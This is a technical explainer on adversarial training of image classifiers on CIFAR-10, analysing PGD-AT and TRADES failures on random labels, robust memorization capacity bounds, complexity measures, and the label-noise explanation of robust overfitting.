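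Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y_i = +1$ or $-1$, and the inputs are centred so that each pixel averages zero over the training set. The classifier gives class $+1$ the probability $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. If the weights $w$ are all zero, it gives both classes probability 1/2 for every image, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to $\epsilon$ moves every value in the direction that hurts most. This lowers $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The PGD-AT loss is therefore

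$$\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big(1 + e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i + \epsilon \|w\|_1}\big).$$

Now let $c$ be the average of label times input, $c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Each entry $c_j$ measures how strongly one pixel value goes together with the label. The function $\ln(1 + e^u)$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average $u$:

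$$\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(w) \ge \ln\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot c + \epsilon \|w\|_1}\big).$$

The product $w \cdot c$ can't exceed $\|w\|_1$ times the largest $|c_j|$. If the largest $|c_j|$ is at most $\epsilon$, the exponent is never negative and the loss never falls below $\ln 2$. Zero weights then minimize the adversarial loss, so the best classifier ignores its input. If some $|c_j|$ exceeds $\epsilon$, a small weight on that pixel value lowers the loss and learning can begin.

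Random labels make every $c_j$ small because positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically vary by about 64 levels around their average, so over 50,000 images with random labels, a typical $c_j$ is about $64/\sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 0.3$ levels. The largest of the 3,072 entries is probably about 1 level, well below the usual budget of 8.

With true labels and classes of equal size, $c_j$ is half the difference between the two class averages. Learning can therefore start at the usual budget if even one pixel value is on average more than 16 levels higher in one class than in the other.

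TRADES behaves differently near zero weights. Its natural loss is approximately $\ln 2 - \frac{1}{2} w \cdot c$, which falls as soon as the weights move in the direction of $c$. Its penalty is approximately $\beta \epsilon^2 \|w\|_1^2 / 8$. Halving small weights halves the reduction in natural loss but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so for small enough weights the reduction is larger than the penalty. TRADES can therefore start fitting random labels even when their accidental correlations with the inputs are weak.

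In PGD-AT, the attack raises the loss by approximately $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which shrinks only as fast as the gain. For a typical random $c_j$ of 0.3 levels and a budget of 8, this increase is about 27 times the gain, however small the weight is.

The same calculation applies to the mixed loss. Zero weights minimize it only if the largest $|c_j|$ is at most $\gamma\epsilon$, so a small $\gamma$ has the same effect as a small budget. The calculation also applies to two other PGD-AT failures on CIFAR-10, one with 80% noise and one with true labels at a budget of 64/255. In the second case, Dong and colleagues found that TRADES still reached about 50% training accuracy.

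| Labels and budget | What the linear classifier needs to start learning | PGD-AT on a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1/255 | A largest $\lvert c_j \rvert$ above 1 level (chance gives roughly 1) | Converged |
| Random, 2/255 | A largest $\lvert c_j \rvert$ above 2 levels | Failed |
| Random, 8/255 | A largest $\lvert c_j \rvert$ above 8 levels | Failed |
| Random, 8/255, with $\gamma$ rising from 0 | A largest $\lvert c_j \rvert$ above $8\gamma$ levels | Converged |
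| True, 8/255 | Class averages more than 16 levels apart at some pixel value | Converged |
| 80% replaced at random, 8/255 | Class averages more than 80 levels apart | Failed |
| True, 64/255 | Class averages more than 128 levels apart | Failed |

The pattern matches, but the close agreement at 1/255 and 2/255 is probably a coincidence. A deep network learns its own features from the pixels, and an attack can change those features much more or much less than it changes the pixels.

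The linear example illustrates only why training might not start. When zero weights minimize the linear classifier's loss, raising $\gamma$ to 1 would bring the weights back to zero. A deep network, however, can change its features while it fits the natural images, and the mixing experiment shows that it can then keep fitting the labels under attack.

Liu and colleagues prove a related theorem for linear classifiers with three or more classes: zero weights are optimal once the budget is large enough. Their proof has a gap, because its threshold depends on the weights and grows without limit as they shrink, so no single budget covers all weights. The result still holds whenever the box around an input contains the all-zero input, because every classifier of their form gives all classes equal probability there. That requires a far larger budget than the two-class example with random labels,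 where the result comes mainly from cancellation between images.

### Unstable gradients or a pull towards zero?

The two explanations overlap, because the PGD-AT gradient for a weight in the linear example jumps by $\epsilon$ as the weight crosses zero, which is the kind of jump that Theorem 1 allows. The explanations differ in what stops the network from learning. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that vary too much for the updates to make progress. In the linear example, the average gradient itself pushes the weights back towards zero, so removing the noise wouldn't help.

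Their cosine measurements can't distinguish between the two, because a network held near such a jump would also have gradients that keep changing direction as its weights move from one side to the other.

Early in training, large budgets seem to keep the network near its initial weights. Liu and colleagues followed ResNet-18 networks through their first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 with true labels. At larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights stayed closer to their initial values and the training error fell more slowly. Persistent large gradients appeared at the end of training instead. This is indirect evidence about random labels, because the networks were trained on true ones. The gradients could also have been small because large gradients from different images cancelled within a batch.

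They describe one way a deep network can get completely stuck. Adversarial training tends to produce dead neurons, which output zero for every image, because an attack can't change their output. If a whole layer dies, the network gives the same answer to every image and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. They saw this mostly in narrow networks at large perturbation budgets, so it is less likely to explain the failure of a network as wide as WRN-28-10.

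Testing larger batches would help to decide between the explanations. They reduce the noise in each update, so they should improve training if variance is the obstacle and make little difference if the average gradient points the wrong way. Dong and colleagues don't list batch size among the settings for their failed runs. They did find that cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 wasn't enough, which slightly favours a pull towards constant predictions. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so a failed run whose training loss stayed close to this value would also fit the constant-prediction explanation well.

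## What do random labels reveal about capacity and generalization?

A standard image network has enough capacity to be robust on nearly all its training images, even when their labels are random. Several common measures of a network's complexity don't explain robust generalization, because some networks that memorized random labels are simpler by these measures than networks that learned from true labels.

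### How far apart must the images be?

Let $s$ be the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels, where distance means the largest difference in any colour value. A model can fit the whole training set under attack only if the boxes of allowed changes around differently labelled images don't overlap. This requires $s > 2\epsilon$, or more than 16 colour levels at the usual budget of 8.

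In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances by finding each image's nearest neighbour with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, $s$ is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 levels. Test images are at least 56 levels from any training image of another class. In SVHN, $s$ is only 24 levels, and that is after the team removed three bad examples. One image had appeared twice, once labelled "1" and once labelled "5".

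The team also proved (Theorem 4.2) that if any two examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier gives the correct label everywhere within $r$ of every example. This classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An example of class $y$ is at distance 0 from class $y$ and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving the input by less than $r$ keeps it less than $r$ from class $y$ and more than $r$ from the others, so the answer doesn't change.

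If each class consists only of its training images, this is the nearest-neighbour classifier. The proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also covers random labels if $s$ is large enough.

### Near-duplicates of the same class

With true labels, the boxes around two nearly identical pictures of a frog can overlap without conflict, because both pictures are labeled "frog". Random labels usually put the two pictures in different classes, so $s$ depends on the closest pairs in the whole training set, including pairs with the same true label.

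CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, inspected the closest matches between test and training images by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set, mostly the same photograph shifted, rescaled or changed in colour. None was an exact copy. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counts about 800 under a different criterion, the same object in the same pose. Barz and Denzler didn't look for duplicates within the training set. If they are equally common there, about 1,400 to 4,000 of the 50,000 training images have one.

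Yang and colleagues repeated their measurement with random labels. The smallest distance between images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 training set fell from 54 to 32 levels, still twice what the usual budget requires. The average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour with a different label fell only from 122 to 121, so probably only a small share of images have a very close neighbour of their own class. Images that look the same to a person can be far apart by this measure, because shifting an image by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge by 100 levels or more.

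No network can give two labels to the same image, so exact copies with different labels make a perfect fit impossible, with or without an attack. The team also measured Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that contains several exact copies. With random labels, the smallest distance between differently labeled images was zero.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the condition as a robustness ratio, which in the notation used here is

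$$\rho = \frac{2\epsilon}{s}.$$

If $\rho$ is above 1, at least two boxes with different labels overlap, and if it is exactly 1, two boxes touch. The table combines the TRADES results of Dong and colleagues with the distances that Yang's team measured.

| Training set and labels | Budget | Smallest distance $s$ in levels | Ratio $\rho$ | Robust training accuracy of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 8/255 | 54 | 0.30 | 99.65% |
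| CIFAR-10, random | 8/255 | 32 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 16/255 | 32 | 1.00 | Converged |
| CIFAR-10, true | 32/255 | 54 | 1.19 | Not near 100% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 32/255 | 32 | 2.00 | Not near 100% |
| SVHN, random | 8/255 | 3 | 5.33 | Converged, but below 100% |

The two teams drew their random labels separately, so the distances in Dong's experiments may differ slightly from those in the table.

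At 32/255, some boxes overlap even with true labels, so no classifier could reach 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a single overlapping pair forces an error on only one image, and the average distance of about 122 levels is well above the 64 that this budget requires, so overlap probably explains only part of the shortfall. It probably also explains only part of the shortfall on SVHN with random labels, where the closest pair is 3 levels apart but the average distance is 66.

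Data augmentation can bring near-duplicates closer together. If two training images are the same photograph shifted by two pixels, a random crop can line them up, and their perturbation boxes may then overlap. Augmentation can therefore also interfere with robust memorization of random labels in this way, but it affects too few images to explain the whole drop in robust training accuracy.

### How many parameters does robust memorization need?

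The nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training image, so it doesn't show that a network of ordinary size can fit the data equally well. Several theorems address how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Without an attack, about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough when $d$ is small, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved an upper bound for robust memorization. (This is a different Li from the one who studied instability in TRADES.) Their Theorem 2.2 assumes two classes, examples within distance 1 of the origin, a fixed $s$ and a ratio $\rho$ below 1/2. Some ReLU network then gives the assigned label throughout the allowed region around every example, using at most

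$$O\big(Nd \log(d/\epsilon) + N\,\mathrm{polylog}(N/\epsilon)\big)$$

nonzero weights. The symbol $O$ hides a constant factor, and polylog means a power of the logarithm. The theorem covers both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. For CIFAR-10, $Nd$ is about 154 million. Random labels put CIFAR-10 at a ratio of exactly 0.50, so the theorem narrowly fails to cover the main random-label experiment even apart from its limit of two classes.

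Under their Theorem 2.3, networks with $n$ parameters can robustly fit every dataset with the required separation only if $n$ is at least of order $\sqrt{Nd}$. Kim and colleagues point out that the proof works only when $\rho$ is large enough, and they establish this lower bound for $\rho$ above $\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that threshold is 0.9998, far above the ratios at the usual budget.

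Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) covered every ratio below 1. By Kim's count, their construction needs $O(Nd^2)$ parameters. Some of the difference from $Nd$ may arise because Li's team counted only nonzero weights, while Kim's team counted every entry in the weight matrices.

Kim and colleagues then worked out how the cost depends on $\rho$. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns Euclidean distance and ratios between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every two-class dataset of $N$ distinct examples, some network with at most $P$ parameters fits the labels robustly. Then

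$$P = \Omega\Big( (\rho^2 \min\{N, d\} + 1)\,d + \min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \sqrt{d}\Big\}\sqrt{N} \Big),$$

where $\Omega$ marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. The first term comes from the width of the first layer, which for some datasets must be at least $\rho^2 \min\{N-1, d\}$.

An example shows how the factor $\rho^2$ arises. The origin has one label, and the $d$ points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes have the other. The smallest distance between points with different labels is 1, so the allowed region around each example is a ball of radius $\rho/2$.

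The output of a first layer with $m$ units depends on at most $m$ directions in the input space. When the $d$ axis points are projected onto these directions, their squared lengths add up to at most $m$, so at least one projected point lies within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the origin. If $\sqrt{m/d}$ is less than $\rho$, the ball around the original axis point and the ball around the origin each contain an input with the same first-layer output. The network then produces the same output for both inputs, although their labels differ. Avoiding this requires $m \ge \rho^2 d$.

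The same width bound holds for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For ratios between 1/2 and 1, Kim's team strengthened it to $\min\{N-1, d\}$. Yu's team had proved that the width must be at least $d$, but only for ratios of 0.8 or more and datasets with more examples than dimensions.

Kim and colleagues also improved the upper bounds, again for Euclidean distance. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, and the $d$ or more parameters that connect a network to its input.

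| Ratio $\rho$ | Number of parameters that is enough |
|---|---|
| Up to $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$ | $\sqrt{N}$ |
| From there to $1/(5\sqrt{d})$ | $N d^{1/4} \rho^{1/2}$, with an arbitrarily small error |
| From there to 1 | $N d^2 \rho^4$ |

In the first row, robust memorization takes no more parameters than ordinary memorization. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the first row covers ratios up to about 0.00000007 and the second covers ratios up to 0.0036, so the random-label experiment belongs in the third row, where robust memorization takes the most parameters.

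These bounds leave a wide range for CIFAR-10 with random labels. At $\rho = 0.5$, the lower bound on width is 768 units, or about 2.4 million weights in the first layer of a fully connected network. The upper bound is about 29 billion parameters, ignoring constants. WRN-28-10, the network in the main experiment, has about 36.5 million.

The theorems concern the hardest datasets of a given size, and real images may be much easier to fit. Their parameter counts are also for fully connected networks, whereas WRN-28-10 is convolutional and reuses its weights across an image. The experiment is therefore more informative than the theory about the capacity of practical networks on this dataset.

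*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) attributes ordinary networks' lack of robustness to the extra difficulty of robust memorization. It argues that training without an attack favours simple, easy-to-fit features and neglects the more complex ones that robustness requires.

### Is capacity the limit on new images?

Robustness on new images is harder to achieve, because a network has to be right around every image a class could contain. Li and colleagues proved that the network size needed can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and the budget is arbitrarily small. If the images lie on a surface with $k$ dimensions, the size grows exponentially with $k$ instead. They conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks have limited expressive power, and that better training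 algorithms would not solve the problem.

This conjecture goes well beyond the proof, which again concerns the hardest cases. Such cases can be much harder than real data. Another of their theorems shows that when classes are well separated but have no other structure, some require an exponentially large network even for ordinary accuracy, yet networks of moderate size classify real images accurately.

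Yang and colleagues also provide direct evidence against the conjecture for CIFAR-10. They trained a wide residual network with access to the test set, and it reached 100.00% natural accuracy and 99.99% adversarial accuracy. A practical network can therefore be robust on these 10,000 test images, although it might not be robust on other images of the same classes.

A lack of capacity also cannot explain robust overfitting by itself. The best and final checkpoints have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the final one is less robust on test images.

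### Four measures of complexity

With no regularizers, the same architecture had a robust generalization gap of 62.18 points on true labels and 99.40 points on random labels. The difference must therefore depend on the data or on the weights that training found.

Regularizers don't explain generalization either, because TRADES generalizes to some extent without them. Dong and colleagues suggest that optimization itself acts as a regularizer by favouring simple patterns early in training.

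The team then tested four measures of complexity. If a measure explains generalization, networks with lower complexity by that measure should have a smaller robust generalization gap.

Two of the measures use the size of the weights. For a network with layers $W_1, \dots, W_m$, they are

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|W_i\|_1.$$

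The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch a vector. In a simple chain of ReLU layers, the product of these factors limits how much a change in the input can change the output. The second measure uses the $\ell_1$ norm, which depends on the absolute values of the weights. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others. Dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the measures the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

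The third measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, defined as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. It shows how fast the gradient changes when the image moves in the most curved direction.

The fourth is the flatness of the weight loss landscape. To measure it, researchers move the weights a distance $\lambda$ in a random direction $v$ and recalculate the adversarial loss:

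$$g(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta + \lambda v}(x_i'), y_i\big).$$

The landscape is flat if $g(\lambda)$ stays close to $g(0)$ as $\lambda$ moves away from zero. The direction needs careful scaling because multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters how much a fixed change in the weights harms its performance. A common solution is to scale the random direction to match the size of each filter in the network, as Dong's team did in their gradient measurements.

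### Why three of the measures fail

Dong and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks that differed in their regularizers and in whether their labels were true or random. Lower complexity, as measured by the spectral norm, the $\ell_1$ norm or the input curvature, did not reliably go with a smaller robust gap. Some networks trained on random labels had lower complexity than networks trained on true ones. Flatness was a more reliable indicator of the gap, but the team still considers robust generalization an open problem.

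A measure that ranks networks this way can't give a useful bound on the robust gap of a network with true labels, even if the bound is correct. Suppose a theorem limited the gap to at most $h(c)$, where $c$ is the complexity and $h$ increases with $c$. For a network with random labels and a gap of 99.40 points, $h(c)$ must be at least 99.40. Because $h$ increases with $c$, it must also be at least 99.40 for a network with true labels and higher complexity, even if that network's gap is only 62.18 points.

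Curvature may fail to predict generalization because adversarial training reduces it around the training images whatever the labels are. A network that fits random labels under attack has a low loss almost everywhere in the boxes around those images, so the loss can't curve much there. The same network is extremely easy to fool near test images. Researchers who measure curvature only at training images will miss this difference.

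Another weakness of the spectral norm in deep networks is that it is a product over layers, so a 10% increase in the norm of each of 28 layers multiplies the result by about 14. A regularizer that shrinks the weights a little can therefore change this measure much more than it changes robustness.

The comparison also has limits. Networks trained on random labels always have robust test accuracy close to zero, so their robust gap is almost the same as their robust training accuracy. The gap varies mainly because some regularizers hindered memorization. A measure that correctly ranks these networks by robust gap may therefore reflect only how much they memorized.

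All the random-label networks were trained with TRADES, because PGD-AT doesn't converge on these labels. They still provide counterexamples to the three failed measures, since a single pair of networks can contradict a general rule. The case for flatness is weaker, because the rule would have to hold across many training methods and architectures. The association between flatness and the robust gap also doesn't prove that flatness causes robustness, although training methods that perturb the weights are based on that idea.

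### Smoothness and the law of robustness

The spectral norm fails because a function with enough parameters can fit even random labels smoothly. A smoother function has a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The failure may seem surprising because a network whose output changes slowly should be hard to attack.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) made this precise with their law of robustness. If a function with $P$ parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the underlying pattern allows, and the input distribution satisfies a condition called isoperimetry, then the function's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{Nd/P}$, up to logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore needs about $Nd$ parameters, or 154 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Random labels are the extreme case because they are pure noise.

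Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new examples. *Does Order Matter* connects the two for squared loss, labels between $-1$ and 1, and attacks of Euclidean size up to $\epsilon$. Let $L$ be the function's Lipschitz constant, $\hat{R}$ its average loss on unchanged training examples, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the label once the input is known. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss then satisfies

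$$\text{gap} \ge \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\epsilon\big)^2.$$

An attack changes the output by at most $L\epsilon$, so the robust training loss is at most the squared term. The expected test loss can't be less than $\sigma^2$, because no function can predict the noise in new labels. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the inequality.

Random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ have $\sigma^2 = 1$, and a function that fits them perfectly has $\hat{R} = 0$. The gap is then at least 0.75 if $L\epsilon = 0.5$, and at least 0.99 if the function is smoother, with $L\epsilon = 0.1$. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because it fits the noise more robustly. Smoothness alone therefore can't ensure robust generalization, which is consistent with the failure of the spectral norm.

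If the image fully determines the label, $\sigma^2$ is 0 and the lower bound is never positive, so the inequality gives no reason to expect a robust gap when the labels contain no noise.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that doesn't require isoperimetry. For functions that fit noisy labels too closely, the bound is of order $N^{1/d}$. When the analysis covers only functions with a small loss, the order also depends on the perturbation budget. Because CIFAR-10 images have so many dimensions, $N^{1/d}$ is only about 1.004, and doubling the number of images would raise it by about 0.02%. The bound therefore barely restricts how smoothly a network can memorize its labels.

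## Does memorizing one-hot labels cause robust overfitting?

Adversarially trained networks memorize hard training examples while their test robustness falls, and this memorization probably causes some of the decline. It is less clear that the one-hot labels of those examples are wrong, or that memorizing the examples hurts robustness because their labels are wrong. The random-label experiments can't settle either question because they show only that a network can memorize.

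### The one-hot hypothesis

Adversarial training uses the one-hot label as the target even at the worst point in the box around an image. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua argue that this is too strict for images that already lie near a class boundary. For example, a blurry photo of a cat that looks a little like a dog may resemble both about equally after the worst allowed change. A classifier with sensible confidence would give neither class a probability near 1.

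When the team calls the one-hot label noisy in such a case, they mean that "cat" is a bad target for the worst-case version of the photograph, though it is still the right label for the unchanged image.

On their account, the network first fits the easy examples, for which one-hot labels are suitable. After the learning rate drops, it also memorizes the hard examples, and its robustness on test images falls.

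Gradient sizes explain why hard examples would matter most late in training. If the network gives the labelled class probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is $p - 1$. Its size is 0.01 for an easy image with $p = 0.99$ and 0.4, or 40 times as large, for the blurry cat with $p = 0.6$. As more images become easy, the hard ones account for a growing share of each update.

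Suppose that 0.6 is also the correct probability for the attacked cat. With a soft label of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the gradient would be zero, so training on this image would not change the network. With the one-hot label, training keeps pushing the probability towards 1. This can extend the network's "cat" region around this one image, perhaps into a part of the input space that contains attacked dogs from the test set.

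### Evidence from small budgets and hard examples

The Tsinghua team considers the hypothesis "well supported" by two findings. One is that robust overfitting does not occur with either PGD-AT or TRADES when the perturbation budget is small. From this, they infer that one-hot labels are appropriate close to the original image but become noisier further away.

This is weak support, because almost any explanation of robust overfitting predicts it. Adversarial training turns into ordinary training as the attack budget shrinks, so the attack's contribution to overfitting shrinks too. The finding does rule out the simpler claim that memorizing one-hot labels is always harmful. Networks trained without attacks also memorize one-hot labels, including those of ambiguous photographs, and usually lose little accuracy as a result.

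The other finding is that networks largely agree on which images are hard. The team trained two networks of the same architecture with PGD-AT from different random seeds, then ranked all the training images by their adversarial loss in each network. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient, which is the share of image pairs that the two networks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient was 0.85, which means the networks agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs. For two different architectures, WRN-28-10 and ResNet-18, it was 0.78, or agreement on 89% of pairs.

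Difficulty therefore depends largely on the dataset rather than on the particular training run. But an image can be hard for every network and still have the right label. A cat photographed from an unusual angle, for example, may be hard because few other training images resemble it. Both networks also trained on the same labels with the same method, so they would agree on which images are hard whether the cause was a bad label, a rare pose or a small object in a cluttered scene.

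The team also displayed some of the images with the highest adversarial loss, which they found hard to recognize and thought might be mislabeled. If so, these are errors in the dataset, which is a different problem from the one the hypothesis describes. The most extreme examples are also a poor guide to the thousands of moderately hard ones.

### Label noise as a mismatch between distributions

Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang turned the idea into a mathematical theory in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021; NeurIPS 2022). (Chengyu Dong is not the Dong of the Tsinghua team.) They treat the true label $Y$ of an input $x$ as a random draw from a distribution $P(Y \mid x)$, because an ambiguous image has no single correct label. Label noise $p_e$ is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one.

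They assume that the original dataset contains no such noise. Adversarial training replaces each image $x$ with an adversarial example $x'$ but keeps the old label. If the true label distribution at $x'$ differs from that at $x$, the old label no longer matches the distribution at $x'$.

They measure the mismatch with the total variation distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the classes is

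$$\|P - Q\|_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |P_j - Q_j|.$$

The distance between two label distributions is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they have no class in common. If the assigned label is drawn from one distribution and the true label from the other, the two labels must differ with probability at least equal to the distance. The average distance is therefore a lower bound on the label noise, apart from a small correction for sampling.

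The remaining step is to show that an attack really changes the distribution. Let $q$ be the data quality, defined as the average probability that the true distribution gives to the assigned label on unchanged images. For a training set of $N$ images and an attack of size $\epsilon$, Theorem 4.3 states that with probability $1 - \delta$

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1 - q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

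Here $L$ limits how fast the probability of the correct class can change as the input moves, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the lowest and highest curvature of that probability.

In the proof, the attack moves the image by $\epsilon$ against the slope, which lowers the probability of the correct class by about $\epsilon$ times the slope, minus a correction for curvature. To show that the slope isn't zero, the proof compares the image with the nearest point where the correct class has probability 1. The slope is zero at that point because the probability can't go any higher. If the correct class has probability $f$ at the image, the two points are at least $(1 - f)/L$ apart. The slope grows at a rate of at least $\sigma_m$ over this distance, so at the image it is at least $\sigma_m(1 - f)/L$.

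To first order, the bound grows with the budget and falls as data quality rises. Dong, Liu and Shang use this to explain why robust overfitting disappears at small budgets and on high-quality data. For a full dataset of 50,000 images, the last term is small, about 0.006 at 95% confidence.

### What a 10% distortion means

To see how slight distortions add up, suppose every training image is the same picture, and its true label is certainly $y$. An attack lowers the probability of $y$ to $1 - \eta$ and divides the remaining $\eta$ equally among the other classes. With $\eta = 0.1$, the total variation distance between the label distributions before and after the attack is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, so at least about 10% of the assigned labels are noisy. With ten classes, randomly replacing about 11% of the labels would produce the same share of wrong ones, since some replacements would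 be correct by chance.

However, the two kinds of noise affect memorization very differently. Every image in the example still has the label $y$, so a network can fit all of them with one rule and has nothing to memorize. If someone instead drew new labels from the true distribution after the attack, those labels would contain no noise by the theory's definition, yet a tenth of them would be exceptions. If the images differed slightly from one another, the network could fit those exceptions only by memorizing them.

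A distribution mismatch therefore leads to memorization only where labels conflict, for instance where attacked images of cats and dogs look alike but have different one-hot labels. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

Robust test accuracy also treats the original label as correct after the attack. If an attack made "dog" the more likely label for a picture of a cat, the test would count a network's correct answer of "dog" as an error. The hypothesis makes most sense if the original class usually stays the most likely one and the one-hot label is wrong only in giving that class a probability of 1.

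It is also unclear how much the true label distribution changes at the usual perturbation budget. People seldom notice a change of 8 levels in pixel values, so their labels would probably change little. Asking many people to label adversarial examples would test the central assumption directly.

### Limits of the theorem

The bound is useful only if $\sigma_m$ is above zero, which requires the probability of the correct class to curve in every direction. If even one direction is flat, $\sigma_m$ is zero and the bound is negative. Many combinations of small changes to an image's background probably don't affect what the image shows, so the probability would be flat in those directions.

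The proof also has a gap. It needs the minimum curvature to hold all the way from the image to the nearest point where the correct class has probability 1, but the assumption covers only the region within $\epsilon$ of the image. That point may lie well outside that region.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bound rises with the budget only until $\epsilon$ reaches $(1 - q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$, then falls because the subtracted term grows with $\epsilon^2$. The falling bound makes the theorem less informative about large budgets, but it doesn't imply that the noise itself falls. The theorem also doesn't account for the distortion in the worked example, where the true label is certain before the attack, so $q = 1$ and the only positive term in the bound vanishes.

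The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true label distribution, but a real attack uses a network. Dong, Liu and Shang therefore prove that a network approximates the true distribution after enough adversarial training. Their proof covers the training images with balls of radius at least $\epsilon$ and averages the labels inside each ball.

Yang's team found that even neighbouring CIFAR-10 images are about 120 levels apart, so a ball with a radius of 8 levels usually contains one image, which leaves almost nothing to average. The bound on the approximation error is then above 4 at 95% confidence, although the error can't exceed 1. Larger balls would contain more images, but a second error term grows with their radius. Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate, especially if the network isn't carefully regularized.

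The theory is best read as a precise statement of the hypothesis. It identifies quantities that ought to matter, but it doesn't establish how much label noise there is in adversarial training on real images.

### Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples

Dong, Liu and Shang's experiments provide stronger evidence than the theorem. If label noise in the adversarial examples causes overfitting, then a network trained on such examples with their original labels should overfit even without adversarial training.

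They first trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and stopped it early, when it was most robust. They used this network to generate one PGD adversarial example for each of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a new network, WRN-28-5, on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs by ordinary training. At relatively large perturbation budgets, such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted, with test error falling and then rising. It did not overfit this way when trained on the 5,000 unchanged images.

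The training examples never changed here, so the overfitting can't come from the attack adapting to the network after every update, which is a possible cause in adversarial training. However, the case that showed overfitting clearly used twice the usual budget and a tenth of the usual data.

As a control, Dong, Liu and Shang added Gaussian noise to the images instead, which did not cause overfitting even at a magnitude of 80/255. Large changes to the input are therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and their direction matters. The researchers conclude that adversarial changes, unlike random ones, distort the true label distribution.

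Another explanation fits both results. An attack on an image of a cat adds faint features that the attacking network associates with other classes, such as dogs. These added dog features occur throughout the fixed set, always on images with other labels, so the new network could learn to treat them as evidence against the label "dog". It would then be learning a real pattern in the training set that misleads it on test images, without memorization or ambiguous labels. A closer control would use changes of the same size and structure that push each image towards its own class.

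They also used PGD-AT to test the two quantities in the theorem. Robust overfitting depended on the perturbation budget, as expected. To vary data quality, they adversarially trained ten networks, averaged their predicted probabilities for the correct label of each unperturbed image, and kept the images with the highest averages. Robust overfitting was weaker on these images at the same budget of 8/255.

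The score is the confidence of trained networks, so it can't separate label quality from difficulty. High-scoring images are unambiguous, but they are also typical of their class and easy to learn. The experiment shows that hard images contribute to robust overfitting, which the Kendall coefficients had not shown, but it doesn't show that their labels are the reason.

### Epoch-wise double descent

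In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model becomes more complex, either through a larger network or through longer training. The version that appears over training time is called epoch-wise double descent. In ordinary training, researchers had reported it mainly when the training set contained a lot of label noise.

Rice and colleagues considered whether double descent could explain robust overfitting. They trained wide residual networks of many widths with PGD-AT and found double descent as the width increased. Yet at every width, the final network was clearly less robust than the best checkpoint. Increasing the width eventually improved robustness, whereas training for longer reduced it, so they concluded that double descent and robust overfitting were separate phenomena.

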